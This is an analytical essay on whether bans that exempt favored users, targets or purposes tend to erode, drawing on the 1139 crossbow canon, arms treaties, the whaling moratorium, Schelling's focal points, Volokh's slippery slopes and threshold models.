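# Why prohibitions with exemptions for favored users or targets tend to erode

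## What a ban with exemptions is, and what it means for one to erode

A prohibition that by its own terms exempts some users, targets or purposes can be called a scoped ban. In 1139, for example, the Second Lateran Council, a general council of the Catholic Church, forbade crossbowmen and archers to use their weapons against Christians but did not forbid their use against anyone else. Such bans are common. A government may stop the sale of an advanced computer chip to one country while allowing it to another, or forbid civilians a weapon that it issues to its own soldiers. A common claim is that exemptions erode these bans because the favored group grows or the permitted purpose expands, until the ban stops little of what its makers wanted to stop.

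After the interventions in Kosovo, Iraq and Syria, people asked whether states were weakening the United Nations Charter's ban on force by carving out exceptions. *Why norms rarely die* (Percy and Sandholtz, 2022) records this worry but argues that norms, the shared standards of conduct behind such rules, bend and recover far more often than they disappear. To weigh that argument against the claim that prohibitions with exemptions tend to erode, one has to know what counts as an exemption, what counts as erosion, and how to tell whether the exemption caused it.

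### Kinds of exemption

Exemptions differ in what they leave free.

- A user exemption permits named actors to do what the ban forbids to others. Many countries forbid private citizens to own machine guns and let soldiers and police carry them.
- A target exemption permits the forbidden act against certain people, states or places, as when the council of 1139 left archers free to shoot at non-Christians.
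- A purpose exemption permits the act for a stated reason. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, police may use tear gas on rioters, and soldiers may not use it as a method of war.

A ban can also apply only at certain times. The same council ordered knights to keep the Truce of God, a pause in private warfare, from sunset on Wednesday to sunrise on Monday and through certain church seasons. The canon, printed in Fordham University's online Medieval Sourcebook, did not cover the early part of most weeks.

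Legal theorists often use "exception" more narrowly than this. In *Exceptions in International Law*, Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020) say an exception arises only when a rule is applicable to a case but is not applied. A rule is applicable if it exists, it covers the persons, place and time of the case, and the case meets its ordinary conditions. By that definition, the archery canon has no exception, because a shot at a non-Christian never met its conditions. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, draws a similar line using a sign that reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel." Staff who walk in comply with the rule, while a doctor who runs in to treat a heart attack is a true exception.

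As Hage and colleagues explain, a state that pleads self-defense as an exception has to prove it. If the drafters had written "non-defensive" into the definition of the wrong, the accuser would have to prove that the act was not defensive. An exemption written into the definition is therefore easier to use, because the person who relies on it has less to prove.

When an exemption was added also matters. Finkelstein quotes the legal theorist Frederick Schauer, who holds that adding an exception to a rule is the same as changing the rule. In Schauer's view, a rule can have exceptions, but it is no longer a rule if people applying it can add new ones in light of everything that might matter. Finkelstein disputes this reasoning, arguing that a true exception leaves the rule intact. But Schauer's distinction between old and new exceptions is the right starting point for judging a ban's history.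 An exemption in the original text is part of the ban, and only a later addition can be a sign of erosion.

Grandfather clauses and case-by-case licenses also allow otherwise forbidden conduct and are easy to confuse with exemptions. A grandfather clause protects people who were already doing the thing when the ban began. It can create a user exemption, as it did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. But an ordinary grandfather clause shrinks as its beneficiaries die or their equipment wears out, while a standing exemption for the police does not. Under case-by-case licensing, the ban stays in force for everyone, and an official approves or refuses each transaction.

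A reservation is a state's declaration, on joining a treaty, that it does not accept some part of it. Other parties stay bound by the full text, so the same treaty can be a general ban for one country and a scoped ban for its neighbor. States also attach reservations to their acceptance of a court's jurisdiction. These limit what the court can decide without changing the state's legal obligations. In the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment, on American support for the contra rebels in Nicaragua, a reservation about multilateral treaties helped prevent the Court from ruling on possible breaches of a trade agreement. The judges decided the case under customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice.

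Non-enforcement leaves the text of a ban unchanged. The conduct remains forbidden, but nobody punishes it. This gives people less security than an exemption does, because officials can resume punishment at any time without a new law. Non-enforcement is also harder for outsiders to see.

Some exemptions are temporary. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state in an emergency may suspend certain duties, but only as far as the emergency requires, which lawyers call derogation. A sunset clause is stricter because it ends the exemption on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

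### What counts as erosion

Erosion is a lasting growth in the conduct that a ban's makers meant to stop, whether through wider exemptions, tolerated breaches or repeal. That conduct is whatever the original text forbade, read with the reasons its drafters gave. The archery canon protected only Christians, so shooting at non-Christians in 1140 would not have eroded it, however common it was. Growth means more of the forbidden conduct than in the ban's early years, measured by counts where they exist and otherwise by eyewitness accounts. Growth is lasting if it continues after the emergency or government that began it has ended.

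Scholars of international relations have no settled way to measure a norm's strength or erosion. *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (2021) identifies inconsistent terms and a lack of agreed measures, and proposes defining a norm's strength as the extent of the collective expectations around it. The review *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) finds that researchers variously examine a norm's legal form, compliance with it and agreement among states, and often reach competing conclusions as a result.

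Percy and Sandholtz go further and reject compliance as the main indicator. They argue that compliance fluctuates, and that norms survive long spells of disobedience because they sit inside larger structures of rules. This is persuasive as an account of norms. Tens of millions of people live in slavery, for example, yet it is illegal everywhere and no government defends it. But Percy and Sandholtz say a norm must "cease to exist in any form" to count as dead, and very few norms do. Suppose every treaty against torture stays in force while interrogators in more and more countries use methods that the treaties once covered. Percy and Sandholtz would call the norm modified. This report would say the ban has eroded, because its definition is based on conduct, which is what matters to the people a ban is supposed to protect. Both descriptions can be true.

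A ban erodes when repeated breaches draw less and less protest. A single violation, even a flagrant one, is not erosion. *death to norms* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, takes up an argument that American interrogation practices had weakened the norm against torture. That argument rested partly on the apathy of the American public, but the post objects that the indicator to watch was the response of other states. If they protest, and the violator denies the act or pleads a special excuse, the ban has survived the breach.

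When the United States defended its support for the contras, it invoked collective self-defense, an exception to the ban on force, and did not reject the ban itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, asked when such disputes strengthen a norm and when they weaken it. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, concluded that norms tend to weaken when challengers attack their core claims, but stay robust when the dispute is only over how to apply them and does not become permanent. This last condition matters for bans with exemptions, because a badly drafted exemption can prolong a dispute over application for decades.

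Repeal is one route to erosion, but either can happen without the other. A legislature may repeal a dead law without changing anyone's behavior, and forbidden conduct may spread for a century without the law being repealed. New technology can also make a ban irrelevant. Once armies had switched to guns, they had little reason to break a rule about crossbows, so their compliance was no sign that the rule was strong. Percy and Sandholtz call this obsolescence, and it is the only way they accept that norms really die. When a ban falls out of use, an observer therefore has to ask whether people went back to the forbidden conduct or lost interest in it.

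### Four outcomes

A ban with exemptions can hold as written. The exempt users or purposes stay the same, and everyone else mostly obeys. For example, police still carry machine guns, while ordinary civilians still may not. This outcome counts most against the claim that such bans tend to erode. It is also the easiest to overlook, because historians have little to write about a rule that works quietly for fifty years.

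A ban's exemptions can widen when a legislature openly adds a new group or purpose, or when officials redefine what the ban forbids without changing its text. According to Percy and Sandholtz, American officials did the latter in interrogation policy after 2001, creating exclusions and narrowing the definition of torture.

A ban collapses when exemptions and tolerated breaches together cover most of the cases it was meant to prevent. Adding a single exemption can be enough to cause this. For example, a state may lawfully intervene in another country at the request of its government. The International Court of Justice considered whether a request from the opposition could also make intervention lawful, and found it hard to see what would then remain of the principle of non-intervention. Any state could then intervene at any moment, because almost every country has a government or an opposition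 willing to ask.

Panke and Petersohn, who study why norms disappear, argue that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm disappears if its surroundings change, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. Strong challengers do not abolish a vague norm in stable surroundings. If Panke and Petersohn are right, precise wording makes a ban's exemptions harder to widen but also leaves the ban fewer ways to adapt under pressure before it collapses.

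The remaining outcome is closure, the opposite of erosion, in which the parties narrow or abolish an exemption and the ban becomes more general. Private warfare in medieval Europe went roughly this way. The notes in the Medieval Sourcebook describe limits that started very small in France and expanded slowly as the forces of law and order grew. Protecting certain days and persons gave the ban a start, though the growth of those forces may explain most of its expansion.

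One ban can pass through several of these outcomes. The council of 1139 also forbade anyone to lay hands on a person who had taken refuge in a church or cemetery, and it excluded nobody from this protection. Later church laws excluded murderers, highway robbers, public debtors and others, in effect adding target exemptions to a general ban. From the sixteenth century states opposed the privilege, and modern penal codes do not recognize it. The Code of Canon Law of the early twentieth century again excluded no one, although it protected only the church building and allowed removal in urgent necessity. By then the police no longer answered to canon law, so the ban had collapsed in practice even though its text no longer exempted any group, and classifying it from the text alone would give the wrong result.

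### Whether the exemption did it

The causal claim is that the forbidden conduct would have grown less if the same ban had covered everyone. Its defenders propose four ways an exemption could lead to erosion. Leakage occurs when exempt users pass goods, skills or access to people the ban covers. Reciprocity means keeping a rule only if others keep it too, and they may see an exemption as a breach of that bargain. A focal point is a line, such as "none at all," that parties can settle on without negotiation because it stands out, and an exemption makes that line less clear. The precedent effect occurs when people use one exemption to argue for the next.

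The rival explanation is a selection effect. People seek and fight for exemptions for useful things, which are the hardest to ban anyway. Usefulness would then cause both the exemption and the later erosion, so abolishing the exemption would not prevent the erosion. *A Rational-constructivist Explanation for the Evolution and Decline of the Norm* makes a similar argument about the norm against hiring mercenaries. It argues that states adopted the norm when they saw military utility in following it, and rejected it by the same logic.

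The selection effect can make exemptions seem to cause erosion even when they have no effect. In an invented example, 50 bans cover very useful things and 50 cover things of little use. Exemptions appear in 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. With or without exemptions, 60 percent of the bans in the first group erode, and 10 percent in the second. Of the 50 bans with exemptions, 40 are on very useful things and 10 are on things of little use, so 24 + 1 = 25 erode, or half. Of the 50 without exemptions, 6 + 4 = 10 erode, or a fifth. Bans with exemptions therefore erode two and a half times as often.

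Sorting the same cases by usefulness first removes the difference, since 24 of 40 and 6 of 10 are both 60 percent. This is why the best evidence compares similar bans with and without exemptions. Tournaments provide a limited example. According to notes in the Medieval Sourcebook, the church banned them from 1130, condemned them absolutely in 1139, and adopted severer measures in 1215 and 1245. Tournaments still became more popular, and disappeared only in the middle of the sixteenth century. Knights wanted them, and the ban failed even though it had no exemptions. One case cannot show how a ban with exemptions would have fared, but this one does show that applying a ban to everyone does not guarantee its success. Usefulness is hard to measure in all such comparisons. A historian who infers that a weapon was useful because armies kept using it has assumed the selection effect instead of testing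 it.

A scoped ban can also be compared with no ban. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, judge a ban on all military uses of AI likely infeasible but think arms control may still be possible in specific cases. Where a general ban was never achievable, an exemption might weaken a ban, as in the causal claim, and still be worth accepting.

Timing can also help show whether a ban erodes because of its exemption or because the forbidden conduct is useful. If the exemption is the cause, the conduct should grow after the exemption takes effect, and should appear early among people who trade or compete with the exempt users. If usefulness is the cause, growth should follow a war or an invention, and should be just as strong in places that granted no exemption. When an exemption lapses on a date fixed years before, an observer can also check whether the conduct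 falls, though the exemptions that lapse will tend to be the ones nobody cared enough to renew.

The reasons that the parties gave are the most direct evidence and the easiest to fake. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice checked such reasons against dates. American activities against Nicaragua began in the second half of 1981, and the United States justified them as the defense of El Salvador. But El Salvador announced that it had suffered an armed attack only in August 1984, and the United States never sent the Security Council the report that the Charter requires from a state acting in self-defense. The judges concluded that the states concerned had not behaved as though there were an armed attack at the time. The same check works on the precedent effect. A government that wants a weapon anyway will cite an old exemption because it is a convenient argument. The citation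 is stronger evidence if that government had earlier refused the weapon, and if the reason in its private papers from before the decision matches the one in its later speeches.

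## Why exemptions might weaken a ban, and why they might not

Theoretical arguments against exemptions come from several fields. Bargaining theorists worry that exemptions blur the line a ban draws, lawyers that they set precedents, and scholars of interest groups that they invite lobbying. These arguments rest on different premises, so each fails in different circumstances.

### Blurring a clear line

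The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used puzzles to explain how enemies at war can settle on limits without talking. In one, two parachutists land apart and have to find each other without a radio. If one of them said on the plane that he would head for the highest hill, both will probably climb it, even if the other hates climbing. Each side in a war likewise has to pick a line that it thinks the other side will also expect. Schelling concluded that the line must mark a difference in kind, because a difference of degree offers no obvious place to stop.

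Schelling's example was poison gas, which the European armies of the Second World War did not use on the battlefield. "No gas" needs no explanation, while "some gas" leaves open how much, where and under what circumstances. Armies could have agreed to use gas only against soldiers, only in defense, or only after a warning, and Schelling thought that some of these rules might have made sense. But each side could only guess which rule the other would propose, and one wrong guess might have ended all restraint. He later extended the point to nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. If a commander could use a nuclear weapon on one important bridge, Schelling expected a second target to follow and then a third, each nearly as compelling as the one before.

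The argument against exemptions is that enemies who cannot bargain openly can hold only to a limit that stands out. A complete ban is such a limit, but an exemption turns it into a matter of degree. Neither side can then tell a permitted use from the start of general use, and restraint breaks down.

The argument that exemptions weaken a ban rests on a weak premise, that an exemption always blurs the line. Schelling himself wrote that a rule that discriminates against one party may be the only one on which both sides' expectations can meet. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and the other side left alone the American bases in Japan and the vital South Korean port of Pusan. Korea remained open to almost any attack short of nuclear weapons. This was in effect a ban that exempted certain targets, and it held because rivers and coastlines are hard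 to mistake.

Whether a ban is worded with exemptions may matter less than it seems. *Allowing for Exceptions*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the legal philosopher Luís Duarte d'Almeida, describes the view that a separate exception and a narrower prohibition differ only in language. "No sexual relations outside marriage" and "no fornication" forbid the same acts. On that view, "no gas" is already a rule with exemptions, since it allows bullets and shells, and it works because everyone recognizes gas as a category. An exemption for police is almost as clear, because people can easily recognize a policeman. An exemption for defensive use is much worse, because both sides in most wars say they are defending themselves.

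Schelling was also writing about bargaining through actions, which can't easily convey detailed exceptions. He noted that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A ban with a written text and an institution to interpret it can probably survive exemptions that would undermine an unspoken one.

### Resentment of unequal burdens

Governments that committed atrocities elsewhere still kept many of the Geneva rules on prisoners during the Second World War. Schelling took this as evidence of reciprocity, since each government had soldiers in enemy hands. If parties keep a rule only because others keep it, exempting one of them gives its rivals a reason to stop, because they no longer get restraint in return for their own.

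Some people object to unequal rules even when they lose nothing by them. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Volokh (2003) calls one result of this an equality slippery slope. He imagines voters choosing among no private school vouchers, vouchers for secular private schools only, and vouchers for all private schools, including religious ones.

| Proposed change | Support | Result |
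|---|---|---|
| From none to all private schools | 50% | fails |
| From none to secular schools only | 60% | passes |
| From secular schools only to all private schools | 60% | passes |
| From all private schools back to none | 50% | fails |

The slide from vouchers for secular schools to vouchers for all schools depends on a group with 20 percent of the votes. These voters would most like to have no vouchers, but they prefer vouchers for all schools to a policy that discriminates against religious ones. Once the unequal policy is in place, they vote to extend it. The voters who wanted vouchers only for secular schools end up with the outcome they like least, even though nobody has changed their mind.

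In another of Volokh's examples, a legislature forbids picketing outside people's homes but exempts labor pickets. An American court will probably strike down the whole ban, because the Constitution disfavors speech rules that depend on what the speaker is saying. The court would have accepted a ban on all residential picketing.

But people who resent an exemption can demand that it end as easily as they can demand an end to the ban, and Volokh says that equality slopes can lead to more restriction as well as less. After losing in court, the legislature could pass the picketing ban again without the exemption, which would be closure. Closure is harder between states, because the exempt state is often the strongest and can refuse it. The others must then accept the exemption or leave, and leaving has drawbacks. A state that keeps a ban mainly to restrain its neighbor still benefits when a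 distant power is exempt, so it has reason to stay.

### A worked illustration with ten states

How much one exemption matters therefore depends on how many others each party wants to see bound. The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) offers a way to calculate this. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before that person does. At that point, the benefits of the choice start to exceed its costs for that person. If we know how thresholds are distributed in a group, we can calculate how many people end up making each choice.

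In an invented example, ten states have accepted a ban, and each stays bound as long as at least *m* of the other nine are bound. One state has *m* = 0 and will keep the ban whatever happens, the next has *m* = 1, and so on up to a state with *m* = 9, which requires everyone else to be bound. While all ten are bound, every state's condition is met, so nobody leaves.

If the state with *m* = 0 is exempted, nine states remain, and each sees eight others. The state with *m* = 9 needs nine, so it leaves. Each of the remaining eight now sees seven others, so the state with *m* = 8 leaves. The departures continue one at a time until only the state with *m* = 1 is left. It needs one other state and has none, so it leaves too, and the single exemption has ended the ban.

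If the exemption goes to the state with *m* = 9 instead, the ban holds, because each of the nine remaining states sees eight others and the most demanding of them needs exactly eight. With this spread of thresholds, the number of states that stay bound equals the threshold of the exempted state. Exempting the state with *m* = 4, for example, leaves four states bound and causes five to leave.

A less demanding group can absorb exemptions without losing any other state. If no state has an *m* above 6, three exemptions are harmless, because each of the seven remaining states still sees six others. But if all ten states have an *m* of exactly 6, a fourth exemption leaves six states that each see only five others, and all six leave at once, with no earlier departures as a warning.

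In the example, the most damaging exemption goes to the state that would have kept the ban unconditionally, because every other state's compliance ultimately depended on it. But negotiators usually exempt states that bargain hard and might otherwise refuse the ban. These states are likely to have high thresholds, so exempting them does the least harm. However, the example treats all states as interchangeable, while real governments care much more about their rivals than about distant states. Exempting a major military power could therefore weaken the ban as much as exempting several other states.

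Unraveling in which each departure triggers the next is also an extreme case. Granovetter imagined 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 for how many others must act before they do. They all join in, one after another. But if the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only one person would act. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes such cascades less sensitive to these small changes. Governments are slow and inconsistent about leaving treaties, so a chain of departures could easily stop partway.

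### Leakage from exempt users

If a ban exempts the police and the army, factories stay open to make the forbidden goods and instructors go on teaching people to use them. Some of the goods and skills then reach people the ban covers, through theft, resale or a change of employer. The exemption also makes breaches harder to prove, because an inspector who finds the goods still has to establish that their owner was not entitled to them.

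An exemption may also make the ban easier to abandon. Volokh describes a similar effect with guns. If owners have to register their guns, a later government that wants to confiscate them will know which houses to search, which makes confiscation more attractive. A government that has kept an exempt stockpile and trained crews can return to using a banned weapon within days, while one that has dismantled everything might need years.

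Even without exemptions, a ban does not remove supplies. Water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine, which armies used as a weapon in 1915. Where people can already get the materials and knowledge through the ordinary economy, exempt users add little to the supply. Leakage from exempt users should matter most for things that only they make, such as weapons-grade plutonium, and least for things that anyone can grow or mix at home.

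Visible leakage can even strengthen a ban. Volokh observes that some voters who would have preferred no law will support strict enforcement once they see people flouting a weak one. In one of his hypothetical electorates, 20 percent of voters think this way, enough to turn a loosely enforced ban into a strictly enforced one. If people can see that the forbidden goods come from exempt users, the same reaction could lead to a narrower exemption.

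### Precedent and stretched definitions

Whoever grants an exemption has to give a reason for it, and other people can then use that reason. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer used the term "danger case" for the bad later decision that a harmless-looking one might lead to. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman say that accepting one argument doesn't have to guarantee that people accept the next, only make it more likely.

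This can happen when people remember the reason and forget its limits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, part of a serialized version of Volokh's article, gives the example of a 1979 United States Supreme Court decision that let police collect, without a warrant, the telephone numbers a person had dialed. One of the Court's three reasons was that callers knew the telephone company kept such records. The decision was cited heavily in 2001, when Congress debated tracking people's email and web addresses. That reason did not fit the internet, and it had dropped out of the discussion. Volokh found a similar loss in Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's famous remark that free speech does not protect "falsely shouting fire in a theater." A search of news stories found 333 variants of the phrase, only 72 of which included the word "falsely."

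An exemption can expand as people stretch the definition of what it covers. Suppose a court relaxes a rule of criminal procedure for especially serious crimes. Judges are reluctant to tell a legislature that a crime it calls serious is not, so they may apply the relaxed rule to more and more offenses. An exemption for emergencies or national security can expand in the same way if the people who use it also decide what qualifies.

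Critics of slippery-slope arguments reply that someone who can tell two cases apart today can also do so tomorrow, and can refuse the bad one. Volokh accepts that slippery slopes are unlikely if voters are fully rational, have unlimited time, and have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter likes an option less the further it is from a single favorite. A proposal that was unpopular before the first step would then still be unpopular after it. But he argues that real voters, legislators and judges often don't meet these conditions.

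The blogger Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives another explanation of how one step leads to the next, in which the first step changes the person who decides on the second. In its example, someone offers a pacifist a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 percent less reluctant to kill. He accepts because he would still be very peaceful. Now that he minds killing slightly less, he gets the same offer again, and this repeats until he has become someone his original self would have refused to be. Officials who administer an exemption may change in a similar way if the forbidden thing comes to seem routine to them.

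Alexander also gives a counterexample. Parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years without public alarm about other speech, and he suggests that tradition has made this exception to free speech a focal point in its own right. The number of exceptions probably matters. People can easily remember a rule with one exception as a rule, but after six exceptions with six different reasons, they may remember only that the law is inconsistent, and a seventh will seem minor.

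### Lobbying by exempt users

Suppose widening an exemption would earn each of ten firms $5 million a year and cost each of ten million people $10 a year. The public would lose $100 million and the firms would gain only $50 million, but the firms would probably still win, because each has good reason to hire a lobbyist and few people write to a legislator about ten dollars. The original exemption also helped pay for the lobbying by keeping the firms in business. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* describes the wider pattern, in which one decision changes the political balance and makes further similar decisions easier. For instance, if a country let noncitizens vote, they might then win more benefits.

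Target exemptions also weaken political support for a rule, because the people left unprotected lose their reason to defend it. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are hostile to religion and 51 small faiths have 1 percent each. Together the faiths can block any religious ban. If they let the government ban three of them, and those three drop out of politics, the remaining 48 percent can no longer protect themselves.

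Many exempt users want their exemption to stay narrow, which weakens the argument that they will lobby to widen it. A company with the only license to sell a forbidden drug would lose money if its competitors got licenses too. The five states that may have nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have little to gain from a sixth. Such users lobby for strict enforcement against everyone else, which gives the ban powerful supporters. Exemptions can also prevent opposition from the people most able to defeat a ban, as soldiers and police might defeat a machine-gun ban that covered them. Suppliers are more likely than users to push for wider exemptions, because a manufacturer gains from every new customer.

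### How bans can outlast their exemptions

Historical comparisons of arms treaties suggest that partial bans fail more often than complete ones, but many partial bans would not exist without their exemptions. A government that fears it will need a weapon in an emergency may still sign a treaty that allows the weapon's use in emergencies. The nuclear powers would most likely not have joined a Non-Proliferation Treaty that required them to disarm at once. The treaty they joined exempted them from this, and in it they promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone else.

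Volokh uses the term "slippery slope inefficiency" for cases where a measure that most people think beneficial fails because swing voters fear what it will lead to. His remedy is to make the next step harder in advance. For example, a constitutional right that permits small burdens and forbids large ones lets people vote for a small burden with less worry that a large one will follow. This suggests that a firm outer limit makes an exemption to a ban safer to grant, though the limit helps only if the body that enforces it is independent of the people who want the exemption widened.

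Theories of norm robustness go further and treat exceptions as normal. Percy and Sandholtz write that people alter a norm's scope by creating exceptions as well as by extending it to new kinds of behavior. They add that norms which seem to be declining sometimes reappear later in modified form. A new exemption therefore doesn't always mean that a ban is failing. But these points are of little help in predicting whether a norm's scope will grow or shrink after an exemption, which is what someone deciding whether to grant one needs to know.

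Deitelhoff and Zimmermann predict, more specifically, that disputes over whether anyone should have to obey a norm at all tend to weaken it, while disputes over how to apply it can make it clearer. In 2005 the United Nations endorsed a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008 and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the new norm. The debate that followed established that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters.

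Deitelhoff and Zimmermann tested this on the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982 with exemptions for aboriginal subsistence hunting and scientific research. For years the parties fought over the exemptions without attacking the ban. The Makah, an indigenous people in the United States, had not hunted whales for 70 years because industrial whalers had emptied their waters, and the parties disagreed over whether they still qualified for the subsistence exemption. Japan insisted that its catch was research. It also asked for a new exemption for small coastal towns, on the same cultural and subsistence grounds that justified aboriginal hunting. Japan did not get it, and a compromise that Ireland proposed in 1997 also failed.

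During the 1990s the dispute shifted to the ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as temporary while scientists were unsure how many whales were left, but they kept it after some populations proved not to be endangered. Whaling states accused the United States of hypocrisy, and several African and Caribbean governments objected to former colonial powers telling others what to eat. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame this shift mainly on aggressive campaigning, threats of sanctions, and the lack of a body to settle disputes about the rules. Many of those disputes had started over vague wording, including in the exemptions.

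Commercial whaling nevertheless grew very little. Norway resumed it in 1993 and Iceland in 2006, both relying on formal objections to the ban, and together they killed 516 minke whales in 2012. Demand for whale meat was falling in the whaling countries, so the ban was restraining an industry with few customers left. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research program in the Antarctic did not qualify for the scientific exemption. Japan left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters. The scientific exemption had helped keep Japan inside the ban for about three decades, but it had also maintained a fleet and experienced crews that Japan could then use for commercial hunting.

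## Early bans that exempted some targets or owners, from crossbows to expanding bullets

The crossbow ban of 1139, the usual example of a weapons ban that failed, exempted non-Christian targets from the start. It is hard to tell whether that exemption weakened the ban, because historians disagree about what the ban covered and few records show who obeyed it.

### What the two councils banned

Canon 29 of the Second Lateran Council forbids anyone, on pain of anathema (a solemn form of excommunication), to practice the art of certain marksmen against "Christians and Catholics." The Latin text, printed in the historian Jensen's *Løse skud i bøssen*, names *ballistarii* and *sagittarii*. *Sagittarii* are archers. Jensen translates *ballistarii* as crossbowmen, while H. J. Schroeder's English version in the Medieval Sourcebook has "slingers." "Crossbowmen" is the better reading because, as Payne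 Galloway explains in *The Book of the Crossbow*, most medieval names for the crossbow came from the *balista*, an ancient siege engine that looked like a huge crossbow. Under either translation, the canon also covered ordinary bows, which popular accounts of a "crossbow ban" tend to leave out.

An almost identical canon survives from a synod that Pope Urban II held at the Lateran in 1097. Marek's Polish study of the ban, *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie* (2023), says that Urban forbade only crossbows and that the council of 1139 added bows, but the Latin text that Jensen prints for 1097 already mentions archers. Jensen also reports a dispute over whether Urban's synod adopted the canon at all, or whether later writers credited it to him to give the rule of 1139 more authority. If they did, there was no earlier ban for people to ignore, and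 the common claim that the popes had to repeat the ban loses much of its support.

The version of 1097 protects Christians, and the version of 1139 adds the word "Catholics." Jensen suggests that the bishops added it to leave out supporters of a rival pope who had died the year before. If so, the council also exempted shooting at some Christians.

Schroeder doubted that the canon was about war and thought it referred to a sort of tournament in which men shot arrows and other projectiles for a wager. The Danish historian Niels Lund revived this idea in 2011, imagining a fairground bet in which a man let an archer shoot at him from an agreed distance. Jensen objects that neither Latin text mentions fairs or wagers, and that the council dealt with tournaments in a separate canon. His best argument is that the medieval lawyers who had to interpret this canon all took it to be about war. Lund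 replied in *Vildfarne pile*, questioning Jensen's translation and arguing that the historical context matters at least as much as the theology. The war reading still has much more support.

The council gave no reason beyond calling the art deadly and hateful to God. Scharre and Lamberth find a political motive most plausible, because a crossbow let a commoner with little training kill an armored knight. *VII. Broń palna* (2025), a Polish text on early firearms, reports a similar view, that the council objected to the low-born men who used the weapons. It also notes that churchmen raised no such protest against guns. However, knights had faced ordinary bows for centuries, and the canon banned those too. Many crossbowmen were mercenaries, but Marek points out that the council of 1139 did not mention mercenaries, whom the Church condemned only in 1179. Marek concludes that the bishops mainly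 wanted to limit war itself. A passage from *War and Chivalry*, quoted by a user on History Stack Exchange, similarly treats the canon as an extension of the Truce of God.

### Who obeyed

Popular histories often say that Conrad III, king of Germany from 1138 to 1152, took the ban seriously. Payne Galloway wrote in 1903 that Conrad forbade the crossbow "in his army and kingdom," but gave no source. Blumberg, in an article for Warfare History Network, extends Conrad's ban to all of central Europe and says that it made the weapon spread faster. Users of History Stack Exchange traced the claim to an encyclopedia and a 1961 magazine article. The magazine article says that Conrad kept his armies from using crossbows for thirteen years while he urged other rulers to do the same. Thirteen years is the time from the council to Conrad's death, so the figure may come from those dates and not from any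 record of his armies. None of these accounts quotes a decree or chronicle from Conrad's own time.

The evidence for a ban in Flanders is weaker. The popular version refers to a "Kingdom of Flanders," but Flanders was a county. The story probably comes from town laws that forbade people to shoot inside the walls. They could still shoot outside, and Flemish towns had guilds of archers and crossbowmen, each with a patron saint and, according to Marek, regular pastoral care from religious orders. Other accounts misdate or misdescribe crossbow bans. RallyPoint's *On August 30, 1146 European leaders outlawed the crossbow* puts the ban seven years after the council. Blumberg says the English aristocracy wrote a crossbow ban into Magna Carta in 1215, but the charter called for the expulsion of foreign soldiers, including crossbowmen, and did not outlaw their weapon.

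Crossbow use may have declined for a time after the ban. Payne Galloway says that crossbowmen "again became common" under Richard I of England (reigned 1189 to 1199), which implies that they had been less common before. Marek cites a chronicler, William the Breton, who recalled that crossbows were very rare in France until Richard began to spread them there around 1185. This could mean that the ban held for a generation, or equally that the weapon had not yet caught on. *War and Chivalry* says that English and Norman commanders kept their archers and crossbowmen throughout.

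The record is much clearer after 1185. Marek lists 84 mounted crossbowmen in King John's service in 1200, an agreement among the cities of the Lombard League in 1231 to raise 1,500 crossbowmen on foot, and an order by Philip IV of France for 2,000 crossbows for his war in Aquitaine in 1295. These forces were for wars against other Christians, and the canon covered such wars. In 1234 Pope Gregory IX issued an official collection of church law that included canon 29. Five years later, while in open conflict with Emperor Frederick II, he accepted the service of 40 knights and 10 mounted crossbowmen from the count of Provence.

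### Whether the exemption caused the failure

The crossbow trade did not depend on the exemption. Crossbows had killed knights in Europe before either council met, and Richard was spreading the weapon in France about five years before he left on crusade. One could still argue that the crusades kept crossbow makers and crossbowmen in business, and that they then sold their skills in Europe. The Fitzwilliam Museum's *The crossbow in battle* describes Richard's "devastating use of this loophole" against Muslims. He died of a crossbow wound in 1199 while besieging a castle in France, and Payne Galloway reports that people took his death as a judgment on him for employing crossbowmen.

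Denmark gives the leakage argument better support. A 1241 law for Jutland required the steersman of each ship in the naval levy to have a crossbow and know how to use it. Jensen has suggested from this that the levy was meant for crusades against pagans in the Baltic. If so, the exemption kept a Christian kingdom supplied with crossbows and trained men a century after the council. But Jensen does not show that these men shot at Christians.

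Legal interpretation also widened the exemption. Marek describes how canon lawyers divided over wars between Christians. Some, including Richard the Englishman and Damasus, read the ban literally and applied it even to a just war. Others argued that all means are lawful in a just war, so the ban applied only to unjust ones. By 1298 the second view had reached a widely used handbook for confessors by John of Freiburg, who counted a war as just if a lawful authority fought it to restore a right or repel an attack. Almost any king could claim that his own war met this test. Another lawyer, Huguccio, held that the anathema took effect only when a judge pronounced it, and few judges were likely to pronounce it against a king's archers.

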